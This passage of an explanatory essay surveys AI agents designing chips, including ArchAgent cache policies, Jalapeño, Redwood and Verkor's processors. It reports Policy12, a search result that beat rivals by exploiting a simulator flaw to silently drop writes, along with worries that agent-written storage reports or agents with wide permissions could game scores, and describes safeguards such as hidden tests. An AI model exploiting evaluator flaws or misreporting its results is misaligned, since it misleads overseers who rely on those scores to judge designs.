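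Policy62 departs further from its starting point, Mockingjay. ArchAgent deleted the central parts of Mockingjay's code and ended up with something close to SHiP, which keeps a score for each instruction that fetches data. When an item leaves the cache, SHiP adjusts the score based on whether the program ever used that item. Policy62 adjusts the score at every hit or miss, so it learns much sooner which instructions fetch useful data. It also stores a short tag with each score, so that two instructions that share a place in the table don't change each other's scores.

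A program that could only adjust Mockingjay's numerical settings would have found neither policy. Counting uses and scoring instructions are old ideas, but the combinations are new mechanisms inside a known component. Inventing such mechanisms is harder than improving a layout. Sagar Karandikar of Berkeley, one of ArchAgent's developers, described it to Tom's Hardware as a "first sign of life" for language models that design new logic.

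Gupta and colleagues also used ArchAgent for plain tuning. They had it adjust 13 constants in Policy31 separately for each SPEC program, as if a finished chip could change its settings to suit the program it was running. This added another 1.5% in under eight days. A person could do the same work, but it would rarely be worth the time.

### How much people did

Gupta and colleagues write that ArchAgent produced Policy62 "without human intervention". Karandikar, who is one of the co-authors, told Tom's Hardware that "there is still a lot of human guidance". These statements fit together, because the first is about the two days when the loop was running and the second is about the whole project. People did their part around the runs:

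- **Before a run,** they decided to work on the last-level cache, although AlphaEvolve could have rewritten any C++ file in the simulator. They chose the simulator, the traces, the score and the starting code, and took the processor's settings from a 2017 championship. They also filled the prompt with earlier policies, references to the literature and an estimate of how much improvement was still possible.
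- **Between runs,** they changed the set-up when it worked badly. They had tried starting from LRU but switched to Mockingjay because the search then progressed faster. The models sometimes ignored instructions and wrote policies that were enormous or impossible to build, so the team reworded the prompts and added a penalty for long code.
- **After a run,** they checked by hand that a real circuit could implement the policy within its storage limit. They also had to work out why it was faster, which is what the one-at-a-time tests were for.

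Karandikar describes the people as "coming up with new ideas and guiding the LLM", while the model does much of the detailed development. The people chose where to search and what counted as an improvement, and the search produced the logic that distinguishes Policy62 from earlier policies.

### Policy12 and the writes that vanished

People also had to throw out a false winner. In an early experiment, ArchAgent produced Policy12, which seemed to beat Mockingjay by 3% without prefetching and 4% with it, more than four times the margin of Policy31.

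A replacement policy can skip storing an item, which is called bypassing. Bypassing is harmless for a read, because the processor still gets the data. For a write, the changed data still has to reach main memory, and ChampSim has no code to send it there if the last-level cache doesn't store it. ChampSim includes an assertion, a check that stops the simulation if a policy tries to bypass a write. But the compiler removes assertions from the fast version of ChampSim, which the team needed because the simulations took so long.

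Whenever Policy12 bypassed a write, the data disappeared. This made the simulated processor faster because the cache didn't have to discard a useful item to make room, and main memory had one less write to process. On a real chip, it would corrupt programs' data. A program might change an account balance from 100 to 80, lose the write, and later read 100 again. ChampSim couldn't detect this because it replays recorded instructions and addresses without calculating whether the program gets the right answer.

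According to the blog Computer Architecture Today, the team caught the error by inspecting the policy manually. The score did not reveal the error, though it was perhaps suspiciously high. Gupta and colleagues call such cases "simulator escapes" and point out that researchers wrote these simulators for people acting in good faith. A person, who tries only a handful of policies, could make the same mistake by accident, but a search that tries thousands and keeps the highest scorers is likely to find whatever errors the simulator contains.

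This problem differs from the one with AlphaChip's proxy cost, which was a correct calculation of a slightly wrong quantity. PrefixRL never had this problem because its repair rule made incorrect adders impossible. Restoring the assertion would have stopped Policy12, but not a policy that exploits some other unnoticed error. Gupta and colleagues therefore want evaluators closer to the real hardware, such as simulations of the RTL.

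### CHIA keeps the tests out of the agent's reach

Some of the same Berkeley researchers have built such evaluators into CHIA, an open-source framework for connecting AI agents to chip design tools. In *CHIA*, Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues (2026) let an agent edit the RTL of BOOM, an open-source processor core, and then ran whole programs on the modified design. The agent could not see or change the final tests. When a test failed, the agent received only the information it needed for debugging.

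In one experiment, the agent added three sets of instructions to the core, all from published standards for RISC-V, an open instruction set. People supplied the specification, the list of instructions and a "golden reference", a trusted software model of what each instruction should do. The agent needed one to six attempts per set, at a cost of $5 to $46 in model fees. The new bit-manipulation instructions made the core 5.6% faster on the SPEC 2006 benchmark suite, though a single program accounts for about three-quarters of that gain. The core also completed the suite's 25 trillion instructions successfully, which would be very unlikely if it were losing writes.

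Another experiment left more of the design to the agent. The agent had to shorten the core's critical path, the slowest chain of logic that a signal must cross within one clock cycle, which limits the clock speed. In an old 130-nanometre process, it raised the maximum clock speed from about 47 to 95 megahertz. IPC fell by about 3%, so the core was 1.97 times as fast overall. The model fees came to $202. When Cui and colleagues tried the same designs in a commercial 16-nanometre process, the agent's first change improved the critical path by about 70%. This change replaced long chains of logic with branching structures, much like the shortcut in the four-bit adder. None of the later changes helped in the 16-nanometre process, so much of that work seems to have been specific to the old one.

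People stepped in during these runs as well. The researchers first told the critical-path agent not to reduce IPC at all. It stopped making progress after four rounds, so they allowed a small loss. In a third experiment, an agent rewrote a fast simulator to match BOOM's timing. Around the 110th of 202 rounds, the researchers gave it a tool for testing its own changes, and many more of its changes helped after that. The simulator ended up within 3% of the real design's cycle counts on the training programs and within 7% on programs the agent had never seen. So agents can help build evaluators too, although this one tuned a setting to one training program and made the match worse on another.

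CHIA can run an ArchAgent-style search for new mechanisms, but Cui and colleagues present this only as a demonstration and report no new mechanism from it. Their agents implemented features and sped up circuits whose correct behaviour people had already defined.

### Agentic Architect and the choices around a search

A group at Carnegie Mellon University has tried the search for new mechanisms on more components. Blasberg, Kypriotis and Skarlatos (2026), in *Agentic Architect*, used ChampSim and mainly Claude Opus 4.6 to evolve designs for cache replacement, prefetching and branch prediction, which means guessing the outcome of a program's next "if". Each run had only 100 rounds, and a run on cache replacement with Claude cost $65 in model fees. The speeds below are multiples of a simple baseline:

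| Component | Simple baseline | Starting design | Evolved design | Gain over the starting design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache replacement | LRU | 1.056 (Mockingjay) | 1.062 | 0.6% |
| Prefetching | No prefetching | 1.59 (VA/AMPM Lite) | 1.76 | 11% |
| Branch prediction | Bimodal predictor | 1.085 (Hashed Perceptron) | 1.100 | 1.4% |

Blasberg and colleagues give the prefetching gain as 17% because they subtract 1.59 from 1.76 instead of dividing. They also compare the prefetcher with a published design they treat as the state of the art, but their starting design already outperformed the published one.

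Prefetching is still the most convincing of the three results. The evolved prefetcher has six engines that look for different patterns in memory accesses, and every 256 accesses it checks how well each engine performs and switches off the weak ones. The search used only three traces, yet the prefetcher did slightly better on the eight traces the search hadn't used. The replacement policy did much worse on unused traces. It was 13% faster than LRU on the five traces used in the search but only 0.4% faster on the others, though replacement matters less for those programs anyway. The branch predictor's gain came almost entirely from one Go-playing program. Igor Markov, the critic of AlphaChip, told Tom's Hardware that the key question is "whether something that works in five cases works in general".

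Another weakness of the replacement policy is how much storage it needs. Blasberg and colleagues put the figure at 783 kilobytes, compared with 168 for Mockingjay, to manage a cache that holds only 2 megabytes. A chip designer would probably gain more by using that storage to enlarge the cache. The scoring formula rewarded IPC and penalised misses but ignored storage, so the search did not favour policies that used less of it.

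Blasberg and colleagues conclude that "the human remains central", because people must choose the starting design, the scoring formula, the traces and the prompt, all of which shape the result. The starting design seems to matter most, since stronger designs led to stronger results and the search couldn't make up for a weak one.

However, they found that prompts that only described the problem did slightly better than prompts that also suggested known techniques (1.053 against 1.049 for replacement, and 1.100 against 1.096 for branch prediction). This was partly because the suggestions led the model to write slow, complicated code, and 61% of the replacement tests ran out of time. Expert advice on solving a problem may therefore help less than having experts choose the problem. But the differences are small, and the best replacement policy came from a run whose prompt included suggestions.

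### A win over the human champion, with limited novelty

The second ArchAgent study, *ArchAgent v2* (Gonzalez, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), dealt with some of these weaknesses. It took on the Fourth Data Prefetching Championship, a 2026 contest to design prefetchers for three levels of cache at once. The contest sets storage limits and judges designs partly on programs that the entrants haven't seen. The human-designed winner was BertiGO.

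The original ArchAgent made little progress on this problem. A change that helped one level could cancel the gains at another, and some tests took more than 12 hours. So the researchers divided the work into stages:

1. ArchAgent evolved the prefetcher for the first cache level and left the others alone.
2. The researchers froze the best result, and ArchAgent evolved the second level.
3. They froze that too, and ArchAgent evolved the last level.
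4. ArchAgent then improved all three levels together, first for one core and only at the end for several.

They began with the first level because the contest entries had shown that most of the gains were there. BertiGO's designer couldn't have used the finished contest's results this way.

Each candidate also had to include a function that reports how much storage it uses, and the system rejected any candidate over the limit. The language model wrote this function, so the reported figure could in principle have been false. The researchers used other language models to check the reports for accuracy and checked the final design by hand.

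After two months, the evolved prefetchers were 3.8% faster overall than the contest's baseline and 0.3% faster than BertiGO. With one core and slow memory, they beat the baseline by 4.6%, compared with 2.6% for BertiGO. With several cores, they were about 1.5% slower than BertiGO because the researchers had left multi-core tests until last. That decision was hard to avoid because multi-core simulation is slow.

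The first stage alone tested more than 12,000 candidates, and about half contributed nothing. Good candidates became more likely as the run went on, and the best score kept rising. Its biggest jump came between days 20 and 30, when the system combined designs that had developed separately. But the average candidate stayed close to the baseline throughout, and Gonzalez and colleagues take this and the high failure rate as signs that the search is inefficient.

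Gonzalez and colleagues describe language models as good at combining ideas from different areas "while providing limited novelty", and they compare each part of the winning design with earlier work that it resembles.

### What counts as a contribution?

Dimitrios Skarlatos, one of Agentic Architect's developers, sees the same pattern but judges it more favourably. In *Architecture & Systems are Changing*, published in Computer Architecture Today, he writes that almost all components of the evolved designs are known techniques, and that the novelty lies in how the designs coordinate them. He adds that the architect still chooses the foundation.

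If combining known parts doesn't count as a contribution, a lot of human work doesn't count either. BertiGO combines two existing prefetchers, Berti and Pythia, with a simple prefetcher for the last cache level. It also adds path tracking to one of the existing prefetchers and a known method of choosing between alternatives to the other. BertiGO won the championship, and few architects would say that its designer contributed nothing. A similar combination should probably count just as much when a program finds it.

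A better reason to give people some of the credit is that a mechanism is more useful when someone can explain it. ArchAgent produced Policy31, but its developers had to work out which of the four additions mattered. People may not always do this work, though. In the prefetching study, Gonzalez and colleagues used a language model to find which of thousands of changes produced the largest gains.

Vijay Janapa Reddi, a computer architect at Harvard, is more concerned with what other researchers need to know. Writing in Computer Architecture Today after the field's main conference in 2026, he imagines a paper reporting an AI-generated prefetcher with a 15% speedup and asks whether the contribution is the prefetcher, the speedup, the prompt, the agent or the process that connected them. The same loop produced both Policy31 and Policy12, and a reader who saw only the scores would have preferred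 Policy12.

Reddi proposes that authors publish a one-page "design-loop card" alongside such results. They would state on it what the agent could see and change, how it used feedback from the simulator, which candidates failed and why, and who could reject a design. He also wants at least one check that was not used in the search, such as unseen programs or a second simulator. A card can't prove much, as he admits, because authors could leave out an embarrassing failure. But an honest card would make it easier to see how much of the work people had done.

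He also explains why the issue is harder in chip architecture than in games. His fellow architect Karthikeyan Sankaralingam has compared the field's present moment to AlphaZero, the program that taught itself to play Go at a superhuman level. AlphaZero could change only its strategy because the board and rules were fixed, but an architecture agent with enough permissions could also influence the benchmarks, the simulator and the score people use to judge it.

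Some architects expect to keep the job of setting those permissions. *What the Architect Owns* (2026), a book chapter from Harvard, argues that AI will generate the designs while the human architect keeps the authority to reject them and answers for the decision to use them. ArchAgent's developers used that authority when they rejected Policy12 and again when they accepted Policy62, although the search had come up with the mechanism they were approving.

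## Building a whole chip from a human specification

ArchAgent improved one mechanism inside a processor that people had already specified. In 2026, several companies claimed that AI models had designed much or all of a chip. Their claims differ in how much people had decided beforehand and in whether anyone has manufactured the chip.

### Nine months or sixteen

Jalapeño is an inference chip for large language models that OpenAI developed with the chip company Broadcom. When OpenAI (2026) unveiled it in June, the company said that initial design to tape-out took nine months, which it believed was the fastest cycle ever for an advanced high-performance chip. In *OpenAI Jalapeño*, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) count about 16 months from the first hiring to tape-out. They write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that OpenAI invited into its laboratory.

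The nine-month and 16-month figures can both be right. OpenAI taped out the chip in November 2025, so nine months of work would have started in about February 2025 and 16 months in about July 2024. Shan and colleagues also date the start of design work to the middle of 2024, so OpenAI's nine months probably leave out some of the early thinking about the architecture.

Either figure is short next to the 18 to 36 months that *Design Conductor* gives as usual for a leading-edge chip. However, Google had its first TPU in service after 15 months, long before language models could write hardware code. The TPU was a much simpler chip, but it shows that a determined team can be fast without AI. Jalapeño's schedule had several other causes:

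- Broadcom supplied what OpenAI calls "silicon implementation expertise", along with networking technology, and the manufacturer Celestica worked on the boards and racks.
- Shan and colleagues credit a very strong team, a lot of money and pragmatic design decisions. They add that OpenAI had no older software or hardware to stay compatible with.
- Reused logic may have helped. Chip teams typically start from an existing design, as *Design Conductor 2.0* notes. OpenAI calls Jalapeño a blank-slate design, but in its two announcements it doesn't say how many ready-made blocks the chip contains.

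OpenAI hasn't said how many months each of these saved, so outsiders can't work out how many to credit to AI.

### AI's part in Jalapeño

According to OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), AI models explored ways to implement the design, shortened the design, measurement and verification cycles, and optimised arithmetic circuits to fit more computing power on the chip. Given the tape-out date, these models must have been from 2025 or earlier.

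According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI reported three improvements over human designs at the Hot Chips conference in August 2026: 56% for a bfloat16 multiplier, 21% for a block that multiplies pairs of 4-bit numbers and adds the products, and 10% for a 32-bit accumulator, which keeps a running total. The article doesn't specify whether these percentages measure power, speed, area or some mixture, so the 56% is hard to interpret. OpenAI also reported reductions in area of 10% for the matrix units and 8% for the SIMD units, which apply one operation to many numbers at once.

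Shan and colleagues report that the AI-assisted blocks also had better timing and power than the "initial blocks". These gains are less impressive if the initial blocks were first drafts than if they were engineers' finished circuits. Either way, the gains resemble PrefixRL's, because people had already defined what each circuit should do.

The chip itself seems to be very good. OpenAI tested it with InferenceX, a public benchmark from SemiAnalysis, on three models whose weights anyone can download:

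| Model | Comparison system | Tokens per second per kilowatt, at best (Jalapeño / comparison) | Seconds per request, at best (Jalapeño / comparison) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | Nvidia GB200 | 85,448 / 44,960 | 1.03 / 1.80 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Nvidia GB300 | 19,641 / 11,781 | 1.65 / 5.99 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Nvidia GB300 | 18,195 / 11,862 | 1.56 / 5.31 |

That is 1.5 to 1.9 times the work per watt. OpenAI also reports a 104-fold advantage on DeepSeek R1, but only at the Nvidia system's fastest response speed, where that system does very little total work.

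The power figures are the makers' ratings, 700 watts for Jalapeño and 1,200 or 1,400 for the Nvidia chips. Jalapeño drew 550 watts or less in these tests. OpenAI doesn't report how far below their ratings the Nvidia chips ran, so it's unclear whether using ratings helps or hurts Jalapeño in the comparison.

Shan and colleagues got all their numbers from OpenAI, although they watched the benchmark runs in the laboratory and confirmed that the chip solved a set of maths problems about as well as Nvidia's chips. They have three reservations. First, the test used single requests with about 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, which are easier to tune for than the long exchanges of AI agents. Second, the test ran models that were no longer the newest. Third, GB200 and GB300 belong to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, while Jalapeño uses the newer HBM4 memory and its main competitor will be Nvidia's next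 generation, Rubin. Compared with Rubin's July 2026 results, Jalapeño still produced more tokens per megawatt, at about the same cost per token. OpenAI had only engineering samples at that point, and Shan and colleagues expect most production to take place at the end of 2027.

Very little of this lead can come from the AI-optimised circuits. If the matrix units filled half the chip, a 10% saving would free 5% of it, whereas the lead in work per watt is 50 to 90%. Shan and colleagues attribute much of the gain to a simplified memory system and on-chip network, in which each group of cores has its own slice of memory nearby. Those are architectural decisions, and OpenAI hasn't claimed that AI made them.

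The architects did rely on AI in a different way, by designing the chip partly around what they expected AI to be good at. In most AI accelerators, software explicitly moves data into on-chip memory. Jalapeño's cores instead have caches and depend on well-timed prefetching, which Shan and colleagues consider less predictable and harder to reason about. They think OpenAI could accept this because Codex, its coding agent, can search for a good program for each case. OpenAI reports that, for selected parts of GPT-OSS, AI-written programs ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those written by its human experts.

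### Redwood, from two architects to an FPGA

Architect Labs, a start-up in Palo Alto, makes a much bolder claim about Redwood, an accelerator for robots, drones and other devices with limited power that it announced on 27 August 2026. According to *Redwood* (2026), two human architects wrote a high-level specification, and the company's AI system then produced everything below it in under two weeks, including the performance model, the RTL, the test environments, the formal proofs, the firmware and the programs that run on the chip.

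Two months earlier, the Finnish electronics magazine ETN had pointed out that Architect Labs hadn't said where people still made the decisive choices. For Redwood, people made those choices in the specification. How much the AI system had left to invent depends on how detailed the specification was. One that fixed the grid of compute engines, the network between them and the number formats would have left far less than one that only called for a fast chip for robots.

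Redwood runs on an FPGA, a chip whose logic engineers can reprogram after manufacture. *ИИ сам спроектировал чип для ИИ* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, compares its measured speed with that of Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots. With Qwen3 0.6B, a small language model, the FPGA version generated 12.1 tokens per second at 250 megahertz and the Jetson generated 28 at 1,020 megahertz, so the existing Redwood hardware is slower.

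The claimed lead comes from a projection. Architect Labs estimates that a Redwood made in Samsung's 8-nanometre process, the same class as the Jetson's, would generate 49 tokens per second and use 1.335 watts, compared with the Jetson's 28 tokens per second and 2.59 watts. That is 1.75 times the speed at a little over half the power, or 3.4 times the performance per watt. The projected speed is about four times Redwood's measured speed, which is roughly what a 1-gigahertz clock would give if everything else kept pace. Memory might not keep pace, and OpenAI explains in its account of Jalapeño that memory bandwidth limits token-by-token generation more than arithmetic does.

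R&D World reports that Architect Labs calibrated its estimate with measurements from the FPGA, which is better than a pure simulation. It also reports that Nvidia plans a successor to the Jetson for the first half of 2027, with twice the inference performance of the current Super version. A real Redwood would probably have to compete with that successor.

The company did most of the checking itself, and by its account the checking was thorough. Tests reached at least 95% coverage on every block, and engineers found no faults in the first RTL that moved from simulation to the FPGA. Coverage measures how much of the code the tests exercised and how many situations on a list they tried, but not whether the list was complete. The same AI system wrote both the design and the tests, so any misreading of the specification could appear in both. The best public evidence is a live demonstration at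 the Design Automation Conference, mentioned in 凤凰网's *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款* (2026). The analyst Peddie calls the project "a prototype and a projection" in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*.

Architect Labs had not taped out Redwood by 20 September 2026, when iXBT reported that the company was preparing a version for manufacture at TSMC and had yet to do the physical design. The AI system therefore hasn't yet done layout, which earlier software had already largely automated. A chip made at TSMC wouldn't directly test the Samsung projection.

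The speed of revision may be the most useful part of the claim. Architect Labs says it can change the specification and have new, fully checked hardware on the FPGA within 48 hours, except for some full-system runs, whose length depends on the EDA tools. A team that could do this could correct a wrong guess about the workload until shortly before tape-out. Meta, by contrast, needed a new generation of its accelerator to suit language models.

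Architect Labs has a lot to gain if people believe its claims. The Next Web's *Architect Labs raises $24M* says the company hopes to take custom-chip business from Broadcom and Marvell. It also describes the company's plan for a "designless" industry, in which customers would bring a workload and receive a chip, but would still decide what the chip is for.

### Processors that agents built

Verkor, another start-up, has published the instructions it gave its agent, so anyone can see what people contributed. The instructions for VerCore, the small RISC-V processor in *Design Conductor*, were 219 words long. People chose the instruction set, the interfaces, the layout software and a five-stage pipeline, which handles a different instruction at each stage. They also set a target clock speed of 1.6 gigahertz. In 12 hours, the agent wrote the RTL, tested it and ran the layout tools.

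The agent checked its work against Spike, a human-written simulator of RISC-V processors. In one test, VerCore stored the third value in register x5 instead of x2. The agent looked for the cause much as an engineer would, going back through the recorded signals, and found a jump instruction just before the error. VerCore had begun to fetch the instruction after the jump, which the program was supposed to skip, and had failed to discard it.

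VerCore reached 1.48 gigahertz, a little short of the target, and Verkor compares its speed to that of an Intel Celeron from 2011. The layout used ASAP7, a research model of a 7-nanometre process that no factory runs, and Verkor reports no manufactured chip. One of the agent's better ideas was to resolve branches early, so that a jump wastes only one cycle. The agent built whole versions with and without this feature before choosing. The original five-stage MIPS processor had the same feature, so Verkor calls this a rediscovery.

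The agent also made mistakes that a junior engineer wouldn't. One of its models reasoned that fewer dependent lines of code would make a faster circuit, as if hardware ran line by line like software. Without a specified limit on the average number of cycles per instruction, the agent sometimes designed a much slower processor. Verkor concluded that experienced human architects would remain "critical".

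The company was more confident two months later, when *Design Conductor 2.0* described VerTQ, a design that used models from April 2026. VerTQ speeds up TurboQuant, Google's method of compressing the working memory a language model keeps while it writes. People chose the algorithm, the target FPGA, the clock speed, the number format and the model for the demonstration, and told the agent to skip error handling. They offered only their "current thinking" about where the block should sit, and left its interfaces and internal structure to the agent.

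The agent produced a design with 5,129 floating-point units in about 80 hours. It arranged them so that few signals crossed between the separate pieces of silicon inside the FPGA. It also designed its own circuit for exponentials, found that the circuit's polynomial was too inaccurate for some negative inputs, and replaced that polynomial with a fifth-degree one.

One objection to VerCore is that the models had probably seen open-source RISC-V processors during training. VerTQ helps to answer this objection, because Verkor knows of no earlier TurboQuant hardware that the models could have copied. But the agent tested all 36 layers of the demonstration model with only 64 tokens of text, because Verkor had too few servers to simulate more.

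Changing an existing design took much more guidance. When Verkor wanted a network switch to add up numbers as they passed through, it had to specify the packet format, the counters, the buffers and the order in which outputs take turns. This may be more typical, since most commercial chips are based on earlier ones.

Other researchers have kept people more closely involved. In *Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification*, Mohammed (2025) relied on engineers to guide the agents that built his processors, especially in debugging and synthesis. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), which used models as recent as Claude Opus 5.5, a person set the goals at each stage, proposed the main directions (such as executing instructions out of order), approved the work and decided when to stop. The agents did the detailed design and ran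 115 simulations and 40 FPGA builds. The researchers may have preferred to work this way, so the person's involvement doesn't prove that the agents needed so much direction.

At least one small project of this kind has gone to a factory. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person, working evenings and weekends, directed a fleet of AI agents and taped out a small network within five weeks. The chip went on a community shuttle, a manufacturing run that many designers share. Tape-out doesn't show that a chip works. The project built on a theorem from 1990 and research that began forty years ago, so the agents' contribution was to reduce the labour needed to turn an old idea into a design ready for the factory.

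### Human knowledge inside the tools

An agent that works alone still uses tools that people made. In *Can Agents Design Better Chips with a Higher Level Abstraction?* (2026), Ding, Zou and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, measured how much one of these tools, high-level synthesis (HLS), helps. In HLS, a designer describes a calculation in C++, and a compiler works out what should happen in each clock cycle and writes the RTL.

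Two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, received a specification and a correct but slow C++ program for each task. They had up to five rounds of an hour each, and their designs had to pass hidden tests. In one condition the models wrote the RTL directly, and in the other they wrote C++ for the HLS compiler and then improved the RTL it produced. Designs from the second condition ran 2.62 times as fast on average as those from the first. This average is a geometric mean across the tasks, so a doubling on one task and a halving on another cancel out.

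The headline describes a suite of 11 tasks, but the 2.62 average covers 13 model-task pairs from only 8 of them. Each experiment ran once, on an FPGA. Gemini failed to write valid RTL directly for three of the tasks, though it succeeded on all three with HLS, and the average leaves out these failures.

The biggest gain came from a robotics task that deletes duplicate boxes an object detector has drawn around the same thing. With HLS, Gemini wrote two short compiler instructions to split the data into 256 banks and start a new step every clock cycle. The compiler turned the program into 43,914 lines of Verilog, with 256 simultaneous reads and a tree of comparisons to find the best box. When Gemini wrote the Verilog itself, it produced a 378-line design that looked at no more than 32 boxes at a time. That design needed 1.86 million cycles, compared with 127,000 for the HLS version.

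But the HLS version used about 22 times as much logic. Ding and colleagues prioritized speed as long as a design used no more than 60% of the FPGA. On a chip where extra silicon costs money, the slower design might be the better product. GPT-5.6 Sol did better on this task when it wrote the Verilog itself. Without Gemini's result on this task, the average speedup drops to about 2.3.

The agents in turn improved on the compiler's work. In the same task, two boxes count as duplicates if their overlap is more than half of the area they cover together. If their areas are *a* and *b* and the overlap is *i*, they cover *a* + *b* − *i*, so the compiler's circuit tested whether *a* + *b* − *i* < 2*i*. GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote this as *a* + *b* < 3*i*. The two tests are equivalent, but the circuit no longer has to subtract before comparing, and the clock period fell from 3.60 to 3.31 nanoseconds.

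Ding and colleagues see the results as a combination of machine intelligence and the human intelligence in the compilers. I'd-be-lost-without-it knowledge is a fair description of what HLS gave the weaker model: on the six tasks where both models succeeded by both routes, it got 40% of the stronger model's speedup with direct RTL and 95% with HLS. Stronger models may need less of this help. And the people who wrote the compiler don't have to be present when an agent uses it, so the study is better evidence that past human work matters than that future projects need people. (Jason Cong, one of the researchers, discloses a financial interest in AMD, which makes the HLS compiler.)

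In 2025, NVIDIA researchers published Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems (CVDP), a benchmark that tests models on RTL design and verification. Like the UCLA tasks, its problems come with a description of what to build and a way to mark the answer. Even a perfect score would not show whether a model could write a specification worth building.

### How far off is "a long way"?

Dally's "long way" to chips designed without people can be tested against the four strongest cases. Here is who did what in each:

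| Design | Architecture | RTL | Verification | Layout | Manufactured? | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jalapeño | OpenAI's engineers | People and AI, shares undisclosed | People and AI, shares undisclosed | Broadcom's implementation team, with OpenAI | Yes, engineering samples | SemiAnalysis watched benchmark runs |
| Redwood | Two human architects, with AI choosing details within blocks | AI | AI, with commercial and in-house tools | Still to come | No, FPGA only | Live demonstration |
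| VerCore | People set the outline, the agent the details | Agent | Agent, against a human-written simulator | Agent, with open-source tools | None reported | None reported, though Verkor promised to publish the code |
| VerTQ | People chose the algorithm and formats, the agent the structure | Agent | Agent, against existing software | Agent, for an FPGA | None reported | None reported |

All four cases support Dally if he means chips that nobody specifies. But if he means that people must still write and test the RTL, the last three are evidence against him, at least for small designs and provided the companies' accounts are accurate.

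Size is a good reason to think he is right about Nvidia's own products. VerCore, without its caches, covers less than 0.003 square millimetres, and Verkor estimates 5.7 square millimetres for VerTQ. The main dies of Jalapeño and Rubin are each roughly 800 square millimetres, about as large as a factory can print in one piece. The designs that needed the fewest people are small or run only on FPGAs, while the one that competes with Nvidia in silicon had a large budget and two experienced companies behind it.

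"A long way" needn't mean a long time, though. Verkor's agent needed a tightly written specification in December 2025 but could work from a looser brief with the models of April 2026. *Design Conductor* forecasts that teams with such agents will tape out the most complex chips in three to six months, with experts guiding the architecture and objectives. *Agent-Orchestration in Autonomous Chip Design* (Li, 2026) goes further and calls fully autonomous design inevitable, but offers no results. Li, who works at the start-up Nova Silicon, also concedes that exploring architectures, refining specifications and weighing trade-offs across a whole system are poorly defined problems. People largely kept these jobs in all four cases. Two people wrote Redwood's specification, for example, and that would still be true if TSMC produced a working chip, which would be a real advance on an FPGA.

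## Why costly errors and hidden knowledge favour human judgement

Nobody has reported manufacturing Redwood, VerCore or VerTQ, so these designs haven't yet met the most expensive test a chip can face. The main argument for keeping experienced people in charge starts from that test. Step by step, it goes like this:

1. An automated search needs an evaluator that is both fast and faithful to the real chip.
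2. The newer a design is, the weaker its evaluators are.
3. Some errors appear only in silicon.
4. Correcting them can take a respin, which costs months and a new set of masks.
5. So somebody has to judge, before tape-out, what the tools can't score.
6. Experienced people judge this best, because they know things that no public record contains.

Everything up to step 5 would apply equally to an AI judge. The argument favours human judgement only because of the claim about experience.

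### Fast enough to search, faithful enough to trust

PrefixRL could score an adder in about 36 seconds, but larger designs take much longer. Zalcberg, in *AI tools*, contrasts chip design with software, where an agent finds out within seconds whether its code passes a test. An RTL simulation may run overnight, and a synthesis run to check timing may take half a day. An agent that learns from each result before trying again gets about 30 million attempts a year if a test takes one second, but only about 700 if it takes half a day. Running tests in parallel helps, though each new round must still wait for the last round's results.

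Engineers can speed up evaluation by simplifying the evaluator, but it may then no longer match the chip. This happened with ArchAgent, where Policy12 outscored other policies by losing data.

Some kinds of novelty weaken an evaluator more than others. An RTL simulator works as well on an unfamiliar circuit as on a familiar one because both consist of the same logic gates. ChampSim could score Policy62's new mechanism for the same reason. A new type of transistor is much harder to evaluate, since engineers need measurements of real devices before they can model it accurately. New uses also make evaluation harder, as Google found when developers insisted on fast individual answers from the TPU.

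A new design may also lack a definition of correct behaviour. VerCore's agent could check its work against Spike because RISC-V already existed, whereas the designers of a new kind of accelerator have to write their own reference first. That may be difficult. Harry Foster, Siemens' chief scientist for verification, says in Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* that complex workloads make accelerators' behaviour vary in ways that "we don't even know how to describe semantically".

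### What simulation, emulation and proof can each miss

Suppose a chip has a queue that holds data until another block is ready for it. The queue loses an item if three things happen in the same clock cycle: it is full, new data arrives and the receiving block cancels a request. If each of these happens independently in one cycle out of a thousand, the fault strikes once in a billion cycles on average. Engineers have three main ways to look for it before manufacture:

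- **Simulation** runs a software model of the circuit on ordinary computers. Engineers can inspect every signal, but the model is slow. A test lasting a million cycles has only about one chance in a thousand of triggering the fault.
- **Emulation** loads the design into special hardware that behaves like the circuit and is fast enough to start up real software. A run of several billion cycles would probably trigger the fault. Engineers might still overlook it if the lost item did no visible harm and they had added no check on the queue. Emulation also reproduces only the logic, so it leaves out heat, voltage drops and faulty memory cells.
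- **Formal proof** covers every possible sequence of events at once. A proof tool can show that the queue never loses an item, or produce an example in which it does, however rare that is. But it proves only what engineers ask it to prove, under the assumptions they give it. If they assume that the receiving block never cancels a request, the proof succeeds and the fault remains. Large designs can also defeat the tool, because every extra bit of storage doubles the number of possible states.

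According to a Siemens press release, simulation and emulation can run millions of cycles in a practical time, or a few billion at best. The company was advertising a faster alternative, a prototyping system built from FPGAs, which ran tens of trillions of cycles for Nvidia within days. A finished chip running at 2 gigahertz is faster still, completing ten trillion cycles in under an hour and a half. If the queue's fault were a million times rarer, even the FPGA run would probably miss it, while a thousand such chips would together hit it about every eight minutes.

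Some errors therefore first appear in silicon only because the earlier tests were too short. Meta's circular wait may have been one of these. Faster tools would catch more of them, but they wouldn't have revealed Meta's memory errors, because the logic was correct.

Other errors arise where separately tested parts meet. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) warns that a design can meet its coverage targets, pass its proofs and emulation runs, and still fail when hardware, firmware and workloads interact under real conditions. Different teams are often responsible for the assumptions involved, and sometimes nobody has stated them.

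Some missed errors are less subtle. Ashish Darbari, who heads the verification firm Axiomise, told Semiconductor Engineering that his team finds mishandled error cases in the first two or three weeks of project after project, because the designers had run out of time. An AI model with time for the tedious work of checking every boundary condition could probably find many of these.

### How often do experienced people get it right?

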